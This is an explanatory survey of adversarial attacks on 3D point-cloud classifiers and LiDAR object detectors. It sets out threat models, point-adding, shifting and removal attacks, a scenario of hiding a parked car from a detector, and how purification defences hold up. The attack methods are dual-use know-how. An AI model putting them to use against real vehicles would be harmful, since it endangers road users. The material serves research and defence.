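# Adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud perception: threat models and practicality

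## What is a 3D point cloud, and what does it mean to attack one?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, sampled from the surfaces of an object or scene. Each point has three coordinates and often a number for how strongly the surface reflected light. Self-driving cars, drones and robots use point clouds because they give distances directly, which a single photograph does not. Self-driving cars usually get the points from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A neural network then identifies which points belong to a car, a pedestrian or the road.

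An attack on such a system changes the points so that the network makes a mistake. The attacker may edit coordinates in a data file, put a specially shaped or reflective object in the scene, or shine light into the sensor. Researchers have demonstrated all three, but under very different assumptions, so a high success rate in one setting is weak evidence that an attack would work in another. The best-known counterpart for cameras is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes an image model to make mistakes.

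### How a LiDAR builds the cloud

The sensor fires a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long in a known direction and waits for the echo. Because the light travels out and back, the distance to the surface is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. If the echo arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the light has covered 30 m and the surface is 15 m away. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, calls this direct time-of-flight method the most popular one. In the mainstream design, a timer records an arrival when the received signal crosses a voltage threshold, which Guo sets at five times the background noise. Stray light that crosses the threshold can also register as a surface. Laser spoofing, which sends foreign signals into the sensor, relies largely on this.

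A scanning mechanism steers the beam through horizontal and vertical angles, and the distance and two angles give x, y and z. In the simplest case, each direction yields one point, on the nearest surface that reflects enough light. Some sensors record more than one. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presents the Waymo Open Dataset, which was collected by Waymo's test fleet and keeps the first two returns of every pulse. In both cases the points depend on each other, because a near surface blocks farther ones along the same beam and every solid object therefore has an empty shadow behind it.

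Points also thin out quickly with distance. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated sensor attacks, uses Waymo's scan geometry of 64 beams and a horizontal step of 0.1358°. The roof sensor's vertical field spans 20°. If the beams are evenly spaced and every pulse returns, the rear of a car 2.08 m wide and 1.77 m high collects about 2,800 points at 10 m, 700 at 20 m and 110 at 50 m. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) shows that received power also falls with the square of the distance, and eye-safety rules limit how far a stronger laser can make up for it. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) reports that objects in the widely used driving datasets have single-digit point counts beyond about 150 m.

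Those datasets all come from time-of-flight sensors. Frequency-modulated (FMCW) LiDAR, which compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing beam, also measures speed and is much less sensitive to light from other sources. Narasimhan and three of his four co-authors work for Aeva, which makes FMCW sensors, but Guo independently makes a similar point about interference.

### One clean object, or a whole street

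The research literature mixes two tasks, classification and detection, that are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. A classifier names one isolated object, while a detector finds and labels the objects in a whole scene.

Classifier studies mostly use ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) established the usual procedure of sampling 1,024 points evenly over each object's surface and scaling them to fit a sphere of radius 1. Detector studies use road scans, often from KITTI (a 2012 benchmark) or Waymo Open.

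| | ModelNet40 | KITTI | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the points come from | 12,311 computer-drawn models | About 15,000 annotated road scans | 1,150 road scenes of 20 seconds, 10 scans a second |
| Points per sample | 1,024 | About 120,000 | About 177,000 |
| Task | Name the object (40 classes) | Box cars, pedestrians and cyclists | Box vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs |
| Coordinates | Scaled, without units | Metres | Metres |

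ModelNet40 point clouds do not come from sensor scans. All 1,024 points in a sample belong to one object, and they cover even its back and underside, with nothing in front of it. The car at 50 m in the example above has only about 110 of the scan's 177,000 points, all on one side of the car, and the detector has to find them before it can classify the car. A driving system also scans again a tenth of a second later, whereas a ModelNet40 sample has no next scan.

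Whether a change to a point cloud is small depends on the scale of the object. Qi and colleagues trained their classifier on points jittered at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, which corresponds to about 5 cm on a model of a full-sized car.

### From points to an answer

The points in a point cloud have no order, so shuffling the list doesn't change the object. PointNet, the classifier that Qi and colleagues built, handles this by passing each point separately through the same small network, which turns its coordinates into 1,024 features. For each feature, the model keeps only the largest value that any point produced, a step known as max pooling. The final layers turn these maxima into one score per class, and the model picks the class with the highest score. Two side networks also learn to bring the object into a standard pose. Because each maximum can come from a single point,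 a limited set of "critical points" determines the answer. In Qi and colleagues' pictures, these roughly trace the object's skeleton. When they removed half of an object's points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8%. But an attacker would choose which points to remove, and the critical points are the obvious targets.

A road-scene detector has to draw boxes around objects as well as name them. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into a grid of 16 cm squares and groups the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. About 97% of the pillars in a KITTI scan are empty. A simplified PointNet summarises each occupied pillar as 64 features, which are then placed back on the grid to form an image-like map of the street from above. Ordinary image-recognition layers process this map. At each location, the last layers start from template boxes, which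 for cars are 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, and output a confidence score and corrections to position, size and heading. Where several boxes overlap heavily, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

Later detectors keep much of this sequence. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an encoder, a backbone, a neck that merges features and a head that outputs boxes. CenterPoint, introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020), uses no templates. It first locates the centres of objects, then estimates size, heading and velocity from them. The encoder matters to attackers because, according to Chandorkar and colleagues, it often filters out the point-by-point noise that attack methods borrowed from images produce, so a change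 that fools PointNet on a clean chair may be filtered out in a street scan.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) traces the idea to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers were vulnerable to such inputs. A common example is a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon after changes too slight for a person to see.

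For a point cloud P with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a changed cloud P′ such that f(P′) ≠ y and the distance D(P, P′) is below a limit ε. The attacker may move, add or remove points. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants f to output a particular wrong label.

The limit ε is a proxy for whether people would notice the attack. This is reasonable for an edited file containing one object, but much less so for physical attacks, which people notice if the equipment or the object looks odd on the street. Some attacks also succeed without the model making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues create phantom vehicles by replaying recorded scans of real vehicles in places where nothing stands. A detector that draws a box there is correct about its input, but the measurement is false. The literature calls both kinds of attack adversarial, but they need different defenses,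 since training a model to resist small distortions does not protect it against a faithful copy of a car.

### Five questions to ask of any attack

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Answering five questions covers most of it.

1. What is the goal: to misname an object, hide one or invent one? A classifier can only misname, because it has to return one of its labels whatever it receives. Hiding and inventing make sense only against a detector.
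2. What does the attacker know about the model? A white-box attacker has its architecture and parameters, a black-box attacker has no access to its internals, and a gray-box attacker has part of the picture.
3. What can the attacker reach: the data file, the scene or the signal on its way into the sensor? A digital attack, as *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes it, manipulates the detector's input and leaves the physical surroundings alone.
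4. Who might notice? It could be an engineer looking at the plotted scan, a passer-by, or a program that checks for impossible geometry.
5. How long must the attack hold? For a benchmark of single objects, one sample is enough. On the road it may have to work on dozens of scans in a row.

### Hiding a parked car

Suppose a car is parked partly in the lane, and an automated vehicle approaches at 50 km/h. The attacker wants the vehicle's detector to miss the parked car.

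Papers differ in how they decide whether an attack has succeeded. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, count a detection as positive only if the confidence score and the overlap with the true box both exceed a threshold, so an attacker can succeed by pushing either one below its threshold. Overlap is the volume that the two boxes share, divided by the volume that they fill together. Zhang and colleagues count a vehicle as hidden when no predicted box reaches an overlap of 0.7. If the only predicted box for a 4.73 m long car is exactly the right size but 0.9 m too far forward, the car counts as hidden, although the approaching vehicle would still have an obstacle to brake for. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude any object that the detector missed before the attack, and they count either a wrong label or a confidence below 0.15 as success. Without that exclusion, an attacker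 would get credit for distant cars that the detector would have missed anyway. The 2019 baseline detector of Sun and colleagues, for example, had an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 82.3 on vehicles within 30 m, but only 35.7 beyond 50 m.

Cruder attacks require less knowledge of the model. Deleting every point on the car requires none, because a LiDAR detector working from that single scan has no points left to detect it from. Hiding the car while most of its points remain is harder, because the attacker must learn which changes will make the detector miss it. The attacker can do this by examining the model's internals, querying the model repeatedly, or attacking a substitute model and hoping the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

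An attacker who can edit the scan can easily delete large numbers of points, but must already have access to the vehicle's computer or data link. Someone on the street can alter the car's surface or place an object on or near it, and someone at the roadside with suitable equipment can try to suppress the echoes. These two attackers don't need to break into any system, but they control individual points far less precisely than someone editing the scan.

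In a LiDAR scan, even an empty lane contains points, because the road surface sends back echoes. If a car's points disappear, the scan has no returns from the beams that hit the car and none from the road in its shadow. An engineer or a checking program could spot this gap, though an attacker who can edit the file could fill it with false road points. People on the street don't see the scan. They would see a strange object on the car's roof, but not a near-infrared laser beam.

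The last question is duration, which matters because driving systems track objects from scan to scan. Sun and colleagues' baseline tracker gives each object a score between 0 and 3, raises it with every matching detection and subtracts 0.3 for every scan without one. A track with the maximum score therefore falls to zero only after ten consecutive misses. That takes one second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 m. The tracker also accepts a match at an overlap of 0.5, so a displaced box that counts as a hidden car under the 0.7 rule can still maintain the track. Zhang and colleagues schedule their simulated attacks in windows of 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at the same speed would travel about 44 m.

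An attacker could instead prevent the track from forming. The attack must then start while the car is still far away and keep working as the vehicle approaches. As the distance shrinks from 50 m to 10 m, the attack must work across about 29 scans in just under three seconds, while the number of points on the car's rear grows from roughly 110 to 2,800.

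## How can points be added, moved or removed in a digital scan?

Most of this research started with a much easier problem than sustaining an attack over 29 scans of a moving street. The attacker alters one ModelNet40 object in a file, and a classifier processes it once. The attacker can set every coordinate and usually knows the whole network. Most of the networks attacked are PointNet or its successors, and many of the findings result from a single step in them, which takes the maximum over points.

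### A toy cloud

Here is PointNet's max-pooling step with only four points and two features.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Maximum** | **0.9** | **0.8** |

Suppose the later layers output "chair" when the first maximum is larger and "table" when the second is. For this cloud the maxima are 0.9 and 0.8, so the output is "chair". Point A supplies the first maximum and point B the second, so A and B are the critical points. If an attacker deletes C and D, the output is unchanged, because the later layers receive only the two maxima, which are still 0.9 and 0.8.

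If the attacker deletes A instead, the largest remaining value of feature 1 is C's 0.5, and the answer becomes "table". Adding a fifth point with features 0.2 and 1.0 has the same effect, even with all four original points in place, because 1.0 is greater than 0.9. Moving D to a position where its second feature is 0.95 also changes the answer to "table". In general, an added point can only raise a maximum, a deleted point can only lower one, and a moved point can do either.

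Qi and colleagues proved the general version. Every cloud S has a critical set C and a larger set N, such that any cloud containing all of C and staying inside N gets the same output as S. N consists of all the positions whose features do not exceed the current maxima. They presented this as a reason for PointNet's robustness, since lost points and stray noise often leave the output unchanged. It also means that an attacker who wants to change the output must remove part of C or put a point outside N.

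The theorem also limits C to at most one point per feature. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, every point could be in C, so this limit doesn't guarantee any spare points. Only experiments, such as those in which Qi and colleagues removed points at random, show that real clouds have many.

Real clouds are also much denser than the toy one. Other points on the same edge or corner as A would have a first feature of perhaps 0.88 or 0.87, so deleting A alone would barely lower the maximum. To lower it much, the attacker has to delete the nearby points too. But a single added point with a high enough value raises the maximum, however many points the cloud contains. Removal should therefore take more points than addition, which is consistent with the experiments below.

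The toy example also leaves out PointNet's two pose-adjusting side networks. These networks take their own maxima, so a point can affect the output through them even if it supplies no maximum in the main network.

### Searching for a wrong answer

In a real network the features are complicated functions of position, and the attacker has to search for positions that work. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, turned this search into an optimisation problem. (Charles Qi, the second author, is also the first author of PointNet.) For an original cloud x and a target label t, their attack looks for a cloud x′ that minimises

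f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′), where f(x′) = max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t).

The scores are the numbers that the network converts to probabilities. If a bottle scores 7 as a bottle and 4 as an airplane, and the attacker wants it classified as an airplane, then f is 3. Once the airplane score equals the bottle score, f is zero and only D, which measures how much the geometry has changed, is left to reduce.

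The weight λ sets the penalty for changing the geometry. If it is too small, the changes become obvious, and if it is too large, the optimisation barely changes the object and the attack fails. Xiang and colleagues searched for a good λ for each attack, usually in ten steps, and kept the successful cloud with the smallest change. At every step of the optimisation, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a small movement of each point would change the total. Computing it requires the network's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

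They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet classify each object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if PointNet gave the attacker's chosen label, which is harder than causing any wrong label, the standard many later studies use. But the altered points went straight to the classifier, and D had no fixed limit. A large change increased the penalty, but the attempt still counted as a success if PointNet gave the chosen label.

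When the attack could move all 1,024 points, it succeeded in every attempt. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005 (roughly 1 cm on a full-sized car), and most of the others by less than 0.03 (roughly 8 cm). The random jitter that Qi and colleagues used in training moves most points further than the attack does. But random shifts can help the right answer as easily as hurt it, while the attack uses the gradient to choose shifts that favour the wrong one.

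The attack that adds **scattered new points** also reached 100%. It starts by duplicating critical points, which has no effect on PointNet because a copy has the same features as the original and can't raise a maximum. The optimisation then moves the copies away from the object until the label changes. Xiang and colleagues counted only points that ended up more than 0.01 from the original cloud. On average, there were 51 when D was the Chamfer distance (based on the average gap) and 88 when it was the Hausdorff distance (based on the largest gap). With the Chamfer penalty, the farthest point was 0.42 from the object, which is more than a metre on the scale of a car.

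**Clusters and small objects.** The attacker may also add one to three compact shapes without changing the original points. Xiang and colleagues chose starting positions for the shapes by collecting critical points from eight objects of the target class and finding where these points bunch together. In one version, each shape is a ball-like cluster of 32 points. In the other, it is a 64-point airplane at three-tenths of the normal size, which the optimisation may bend slightly. They chose airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the object.

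| Shapes added | Clusters, average | Clusters, hardest pair of classes | Airplanes, average | Airplanes, hardest pair of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78.8% | 4% | 54.6% | 8% |
| Two | 98.2% | 64% | 93.8% | 20% |
| Three | 99.3% | 80% | 97.3% | 56% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. Each pair of classes has 25 attempts, so 4% means that a single cluster worked on one object out of 25. Single clusters were also fairly large, with their two farthest points 0.54 apart on average, or about 1.4 m on a car, compared with 0.18 for each of three clusters. The paper's abstract claims more than 99% success for all targeted attacks, but the results for airplanes and for fewer than three clusters do not match that claim.

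Xiang and colleagues left open how anyone would produce the scattered points in the real world. The drone scenario has a similar problem, because the 64 points cover the whole surface of each airplane, including the side hidden from a scanner.

### Removing points

Xiang and colleagues did not let their attacker delete points. Deletion is difficult to optimise because a point is either in the file or not, with no small change between the two for computing a gradient. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 10^200 ways to choose 200 points out of 1,024.

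In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) moved points towards the centre of the object as a substitute for deleting them. After scaling, all objects have their centre in about the same place, so a point there gives the network almost no information about the shape. To test this, they made two versions of each of thousands of clouds, one with 100 points deleted and one with the same 100 points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of cases.

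Sliding does have a gradient. Let L be the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and let rᵢ be the distance of point i from the centre. Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · δ. The saliency score builds on this:

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

Zheng and colleagues measure distance as r^(−α) instead of r, which gives the score its extra power of r. They set α to 1, so the score grows with the square of the distance. If the loss is equally sensitive to two points, one at 0.9 from the centre and one at 0.3, the outer point scores nine times as high. Removing a point with a high score should hurt the classifier, and removing one with a negative score should help it.

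In PointNet, the gradient reaches a point only through the maxima that the point supplies. A point that supplies none scores zero, even if it would supply one once its neighbour was deleted. Calculating the scores once would miss such points, so Zheng and colleagues delete the five highest-scoring points, recalculate the scores of the remaining points, and repeat. Removing 200 points takes 40 rounds.

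PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 87.7% after 200 points were removed at random, and 44.3% after the paper's method chose which 200 to remove. Deleting the points that supply the most maxima instead reduced accuracy to 58.1%. This simpler method counts how many features a point controls but ignores how much those features matter for the answer. The paper shows the results for 100 points only as a curve. With 600 points removed, its method brought accuracy close to zero, while random removal left it above 80%.

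Two newer networks held up better. PointNet++, which applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods and then to larger ones, kept 58.5% accuracy after losing 200 selected points. DGCNN, which describes each point together with its nearest neighbours, kept 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that DGCNN's use of local detail makes up for some of the missing points.

Removing points is a weaker attack than adding them. Removing a fifth of the cloud made PointNet misclassify about half of the objects it would otherwise have classified correctly, whereas Xiang and colleagues could obtain any label they wanted by adding 51 points. It's debatable whether all of the misclassifications caused by removal are errors. The removed points tend to sit together in one part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues report that people also took some of the remaining clouds for different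 objects.

Removing points with negative scores also raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. A classifier in use can't improve its accuracy this way, because calculating the loss requires the correct label, which it does not have.

Geometry alone can partly predict which points are worth deleting. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, described every point by 14 measurements, such as its distance from the centre and how far it sticks out from its neighbours. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the saliency score from these measurements. More than half of the 200 points that the formula ranked highest were also among the 200 with the highest true scores. Deleting 100 points chosen this way came within 2 to 4 percentage points of the white-box attack's success rate on three of the four networks they tested, the exception being PointNet.

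### How few points are enough?

Xiang and colleagues penalised the size of the change, and their shifting attack could spread it over the whole cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, also penalised the number of points involved. Their attack minimises

λ₁ · (number of points changed) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + h(P′),

where h is a misclassification loss like f above, except that any wrong label will do. A count runs into the same difficulty as deletion, since it jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore give each point a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1, and penalise the sum of the switches. When the optimisation ends, the points whose switch has reached zero go back to their original positions.

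On ModelNet40, moving an average of 36 of an object's 1,024 points made PointNet mislabel it in 89.4% of cases. Adding 38 points worked in 89.0%. PointNet++ was fooled almost as often, but this took 59 moved points. DGCNN was again the most resistant. The attack moved 107 points and succeeded in 62.2% of cases. Results were similar on ScanObjectNN, a collection of objects scanned in real rooms, with gaps and background clutter, where moving 34 points fooled PointNet in 91.7% of cases.

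These experiments also support the critical-point explanation. The optimisation started from a random selection of points, without any information about which ones were critical. About half of the points it eventually selected were critical, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues re-ran the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, adapted so that any wrong label counted as a success. It moved 967 points and succeeded in 85.9% of cases. The original attack succeeded in 100%, even though its goal was harder, so something in the set-up must account for the difference, perhaps the limit of 250 optimisation steps. Success rates for older attacks often come from a competitor's re-run like this, and a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points between two attacks doesn't mean much when a change of set-up can lower the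 success rate by 14.

### Cleaning the cloud first

The simplest defense is to clean the cloud before classifying it. Random sampling deletes points at random. Outlier removal deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours, which include many of the scattered points. DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a neural network to fill the surface with new points. IF-Defense estimates the object's underlying surface and moves the points back onto it.

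Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, compared these methods with their own under 11 attacks, all of which aimed for any wrong label. These are the accuracies for PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Defence | No attack | Scattered points added | Points shifted | Points dropped | Average of 11 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 6.0% |
| Random sampling | 86.1% | 81.5% | 79.7% | 34.6% | 55.7% |
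| Outlier removal | 86.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 38.6% | 65.8% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 82.4% | 84.8% | 44.6% | 72.3% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 58.3% | 80.6% |
| APC | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 84.7% |

The columns for added and shifted points show results for the attacks of Xiang and colleagues. Without a defence, the classifier labels no object correctly. With outlier removal, which involves no learning, accuracy is within 6 percentage points of its level without an attack. The well-known 100% success rate from 2018 is therefore best read as a historical result for an undefended 2016 classifier.

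Deleting points at random probably helps so much, even though many of the attacker's points survive, because the attack stops close to the decision boundary. The loss reaches zero once the target class ties for the top score, and the penalty on D then discourages any further change. The finished cloud is therefore only just inside the wrong class, and almost any disturbance can move it back out. An attacker could guard against this by requiring the wrong label to lead by a clear margin, but this would require a larger change to the cloud.

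Dropped points are harder to deal with because they leave nothing suspicious to delete. Random sampling makes their effect slightly worse. Outlier removal also does badly against newer attacks that keep the changed points on a smooth surface. One of these, HiT, hides its changes in strongly curved parts of the object and leaves PointNet with 16.7% accuracy after outlier removal.

The more elaborate methods have drawbacks that don't appear in the PointNet figures. DUP-Net cuts DGCNN's accuracy on untouched ModelNet40 objects from 90.1% to 54.2%. IF-Defense cuts PointNet's accuracy on untouched ScanObjectNN scans from 80.4% to 43.3%, so a defence that works on complete computer-drawn objects can greatly reduce accuracy on incomplete real ones. IF-Defense also takes 3.2 seconds per object, while a car's LiDAR produces a new scan every tenth of a second.

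### Two purifiers from 2026

APC, the method in the last row of the table, is a small neural network with 0.2 million parameters, about 7% as many as PointNet. For each point in a suspect cloud, it produces a correction meant to undo the attacker's shift. Jung and colleagues trained it on pairs of clean and attacked clouds to bring the points and PointNet's internal features close to their original values and to restore the right label. They run outlier removal first, so the last row shows the two methods together. Processing one object takes 0.002 seconds.

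APC cannot create points, but it can move the remaining ones into a gap, which probably explains why it does so well against dropping. It was also trained on dropping, along with HiT and one other attack. That doesn't seem to have inflated its overall result, since it averaged 85.3% against the eight attacks it had not seen, slightly above its average for all 11. Training on several attacks did matter, as versions trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% against that attack but only 74.8% against the others.

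On ScanObjectNN, PointNet with APC averaged 76.1% accuracy under seven attacks and lost no accuracy on untouched objects. APC's weakest result came from moving it between classifiers. When it was trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN and then used with PointNet, it averaged 77.2% on ModelNet40, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense, although Jung and colleagues write that APC consistently beats the older cleaning methods in this setting.

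Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use no training in *PWAVEP*. They link every point to its 20 nearest neighbours and examine how the coordinates vary along these links. Slow variation describes the overall shape, and fast variation is jitter between neighbours. They argue mathematically that, for the same total movement, jitter is less noticeable than a slow bend because the displacements largely cancel out within each neighbourhood. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will therefore tend to use jitter. When they injected equal disturbance at each of ten frequencies, the earth mover's distance, one measure of visible change, fell as the frequency rose.

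PWAVEP separates the two kinds of variation with wavelets, which show how fast the coordinates vary and where. It gives each point a risk score that combines how strongly the classifier reacts to fast variation at that point with how unusual the spacing around it is. It then deletes the riskiest 1% of points and filters out the most suspicious band of variation in the next 9%. In a cloud of 1,024 points, that means deleting about 10 and smoothing about 92.

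Li and colleagues tested PWAVEP on four classifiers against five attacks designed to be hard to notice. Under attack, accuracy on ModelNet40 was between 0% and 8% without a defence and between 66% and 90% with PWAVEP. The defence lowered accuracy on untouched objects by about 1%. The paper's headline figure of 97% fits ShapeNet, another collection of computer-drawn objects, where scores were generally higher. Most of the improvement may not come from the wavelets, since a plain filter that removes all fast variation, which Li and colleagues built for comparison, comes close to PWAVEP's accuracy in many of the tests and exceeds it in a few.

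In a separate test with added points, PWAVEP raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 2.3% to 91.1%. That is higher than the 89.2% that Qi and colleagues reported for PointNet on untouched objects, so the test may leave out objects that PointNet misclassifies even without an attack.

Against HiT, APC scores 85.9% and PWAVEP 66.5%, both with PointNet on ModelNet40, but this comparison tells us very little about which purifier is better. Both papers also test plain outlier removal under this attack, and it scores 16.7% in Jung and colleagues' test and 59.6% in Li and colleagues' test. Because the same defence on the same classifier differs by 43 points, the two groups can't have faced the same version of the attack.

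### If the attacker knows about the defence

In both papers' main experiments, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but designs the attack without accounting for the purifier that then cleans the cloud. Both groups describe these tests as white-box, and Jung and colleagues call this setting the upper bound of attack strength, but the upper bound would be an attacker who also has a copy of the purifier.

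In Jung and colleagues' test, outlier removal brings DGCNN's accuracy back to 87.8% after Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack. After the KNN attack, accuracy with outlier removal is only 31.7%. KNN adds a penalty that keeps each shifted point close to its neighbours, so that fewer points are removed as outliers. Li and colleagues also cite a 2020 attack that Ma and colleagues designed to defeat outlier removal.

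APC looks vulnerable to the same approach because it is an ordinary neural network. An attacker with a copy could place it in front of the classifier and compute the gradient through both. Jung and colleagues' preliminary outlier removal would make this harder because it deletes points, but Zheng and colleagues showed in 2018 that a smooth substitute for deletion can work well. PWAVEP would be more difficult to attack, since it ranks the points and its scores depend on the classifier's gradient. That dependence could also be a weakness, because PWAVEP doesn't have the true label and uses the classifier's current answer instead, which is wrong after a successful attack.

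Neither paper reports accuracy against an attack that takes the purifier into account. The 84.7% for APC and the 66% to 90% for PWAVEP were measured against attackers who did not know the purifier was there.

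## Would a person notice the altered scan?

Most of the attacks above penalise or limit D, the distance between the original cloud and the altered one, assuming that people won't notice a change with a small D. Papers that call an attack imperceptible often rely on D or on the authors' own inspection of a few pictures. A few papers report viewers' answers, which only partly agree with the distances.

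### One stray point

The two usual choices for D, Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, start from the same measurements. For every point in either cloud, find the gap to the nearest point in the other cloud. In the version that Kim and colleagues use:

- **Chamfer distance** averages the gaps over each cloud and takes the larger of the two averages.
- **Hausdorff distance** takes the largest single gap.

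If an attacker adds one point to a cloud of 1,024, at a distance of 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, the new point would be nearly 80 cm from the bodywork of a full-sized car. The original points haven't moved, so only the new point contributes to the Chamfer distance, which is 0.3/1,025, or about 0.0003. The Hausdorff distance is 0.3. Moving every point outwards by 0.0003, less than a millimetre on the car, would give the same Chamfer distance as adding this clearly visible stray point.

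The Hausdorff distance reflects the stray point, but it would still be 0.3 if there were a hundred of them. Neither measure accounts for how a point sits among its neighbours. If the attacker pushes every second point of an object out by 0.01 (about 2.5 cm on a car), the surface looks like coarse sandpaper. Pushing all of the points out by 0.01 just makes the object slightly thicker. The Hausdorff distance is 0.01 in both cases. The Chamfer distance is lower for the rough surface (0.005) than for the smooth one (0.01), even though the rough surface looks worse.

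Papers also use the same names for different formulas. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) squares every gap and adds the two averages, so the stray point would score about 0.00009 and 0.09 instead of 0.0003 and 0.3. Its Hausdorff distance is also measured only from the altered cloud to the original. An attacker could delete half of an object without raising this distance, because every remaining point still has an exact match. This doesn't matter in the paper's experiments, where points only move, but it would make the distance useless for judging a deletion attack.

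### Why stray points stand out

Early point-cloud attacks copied their limits from attacks on photographs, where small changes to many pixels are hard to see. Wen and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold in 3D. A photograph's texture and shading hide faint noise. A bare point cloud has neither, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, and a few points off the surface make the outline look spiky.

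In the cited perception experiments, contours mattered most for recognising a surface, while shading, texture and motion improved people's judgements only slightly. The cited study of art gallery visitors found that they preferred gently curved shapes to pointed ones, but this is weaker evidence that a person would notice a spike, since disliking a spike is different from noticing it.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, had already objected to obvious outliers. Each ModelNet40 point comes from a triangle on the surface of a computer-drawn model, so they moved every altered point back onto its own triangle. This preserves the shape and changes only the density of points across it. Wen and colleagues report that the restriction lowers the success rate, and point out that sampling the same surface again could remove the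 attack's effect. A scan has no triangles, so Liu, Yu and Su also proposed a simpler rule that limits each point's movement to the average spacing between nearby points.

### Keeping the surface plausible

GeoA3, the attack that Wen and colleagues developed, adds curvature to the penalty. For each point, it takes the directions to the 16 nearest neighbours and measures how closely they line up with the surface normal, the direction that points straight out of the surface. On a flat panel, the neighbours all lie at right angles to the normal and the value is 0. At the tip of a sharp spike, the value is close to 1. The attack compares each altered point's value with that of the nearest original point, and minimises

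Chamfer + 0.1 · Hausdorff + curvature difference,

together with a loss that favours the wrong label.

They removed one term at a time to see which mattered, then ran outlier removal on the finished clouds. Every version of the attack succeeded in 100% of cases against an undefended PointNet. After outlier removal deleted 1% of the points, the full attack still succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 82% without the Chamfer term, 54% without the curvature term, and 25% without the Hausdorff term. The Chamfer term, which is based on an average, therefore contributed almost nothing here, as the stray-point example would suggest. The older shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues succeeded in 1.4% of cases under the same filter.

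**Moving points in or out.** Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, let each point move only along its normal and within a narrow band. They compare the effect to zooming slightly in or out, which keeps most of the geometry intact. They also write that GeoA3 still leaves visible uneven patches, and cite a figure as evidence.

**Moving points sideways.** In *Topo-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) do the opposite. After each step they delete any movement along the normal, because they think it lifts points off the surface and looks unrealistic. SI-Adv, a "shape-invariant" attack that Huang and colleagues published in 2022, also looks for directions that preserve the shape. The disagreement with Liu and Hu may arise because the effect of outward movement depends on whether neighbouring points move together. If they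 do, the surface swells smoothly, but if they move independently, it becomes rough. Sideways movement avoids both the swelling and the roughness but can leave clumps and gaps.

HiT, also called HiT-ADV, hides its changes in strongly curved parts of the object. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea and explains it by viewers' expectations. People know what a smooth vase should look like, but have no fixed idea of where each petal of the flowers in it belongs. The method measures how much the curvature varies among each point's ten nearest neighbours, averages this over patches of 32 points, and alters the 16 highest-scoring patches. In the paper's pictures, the flowers change and the vase stays smooth.

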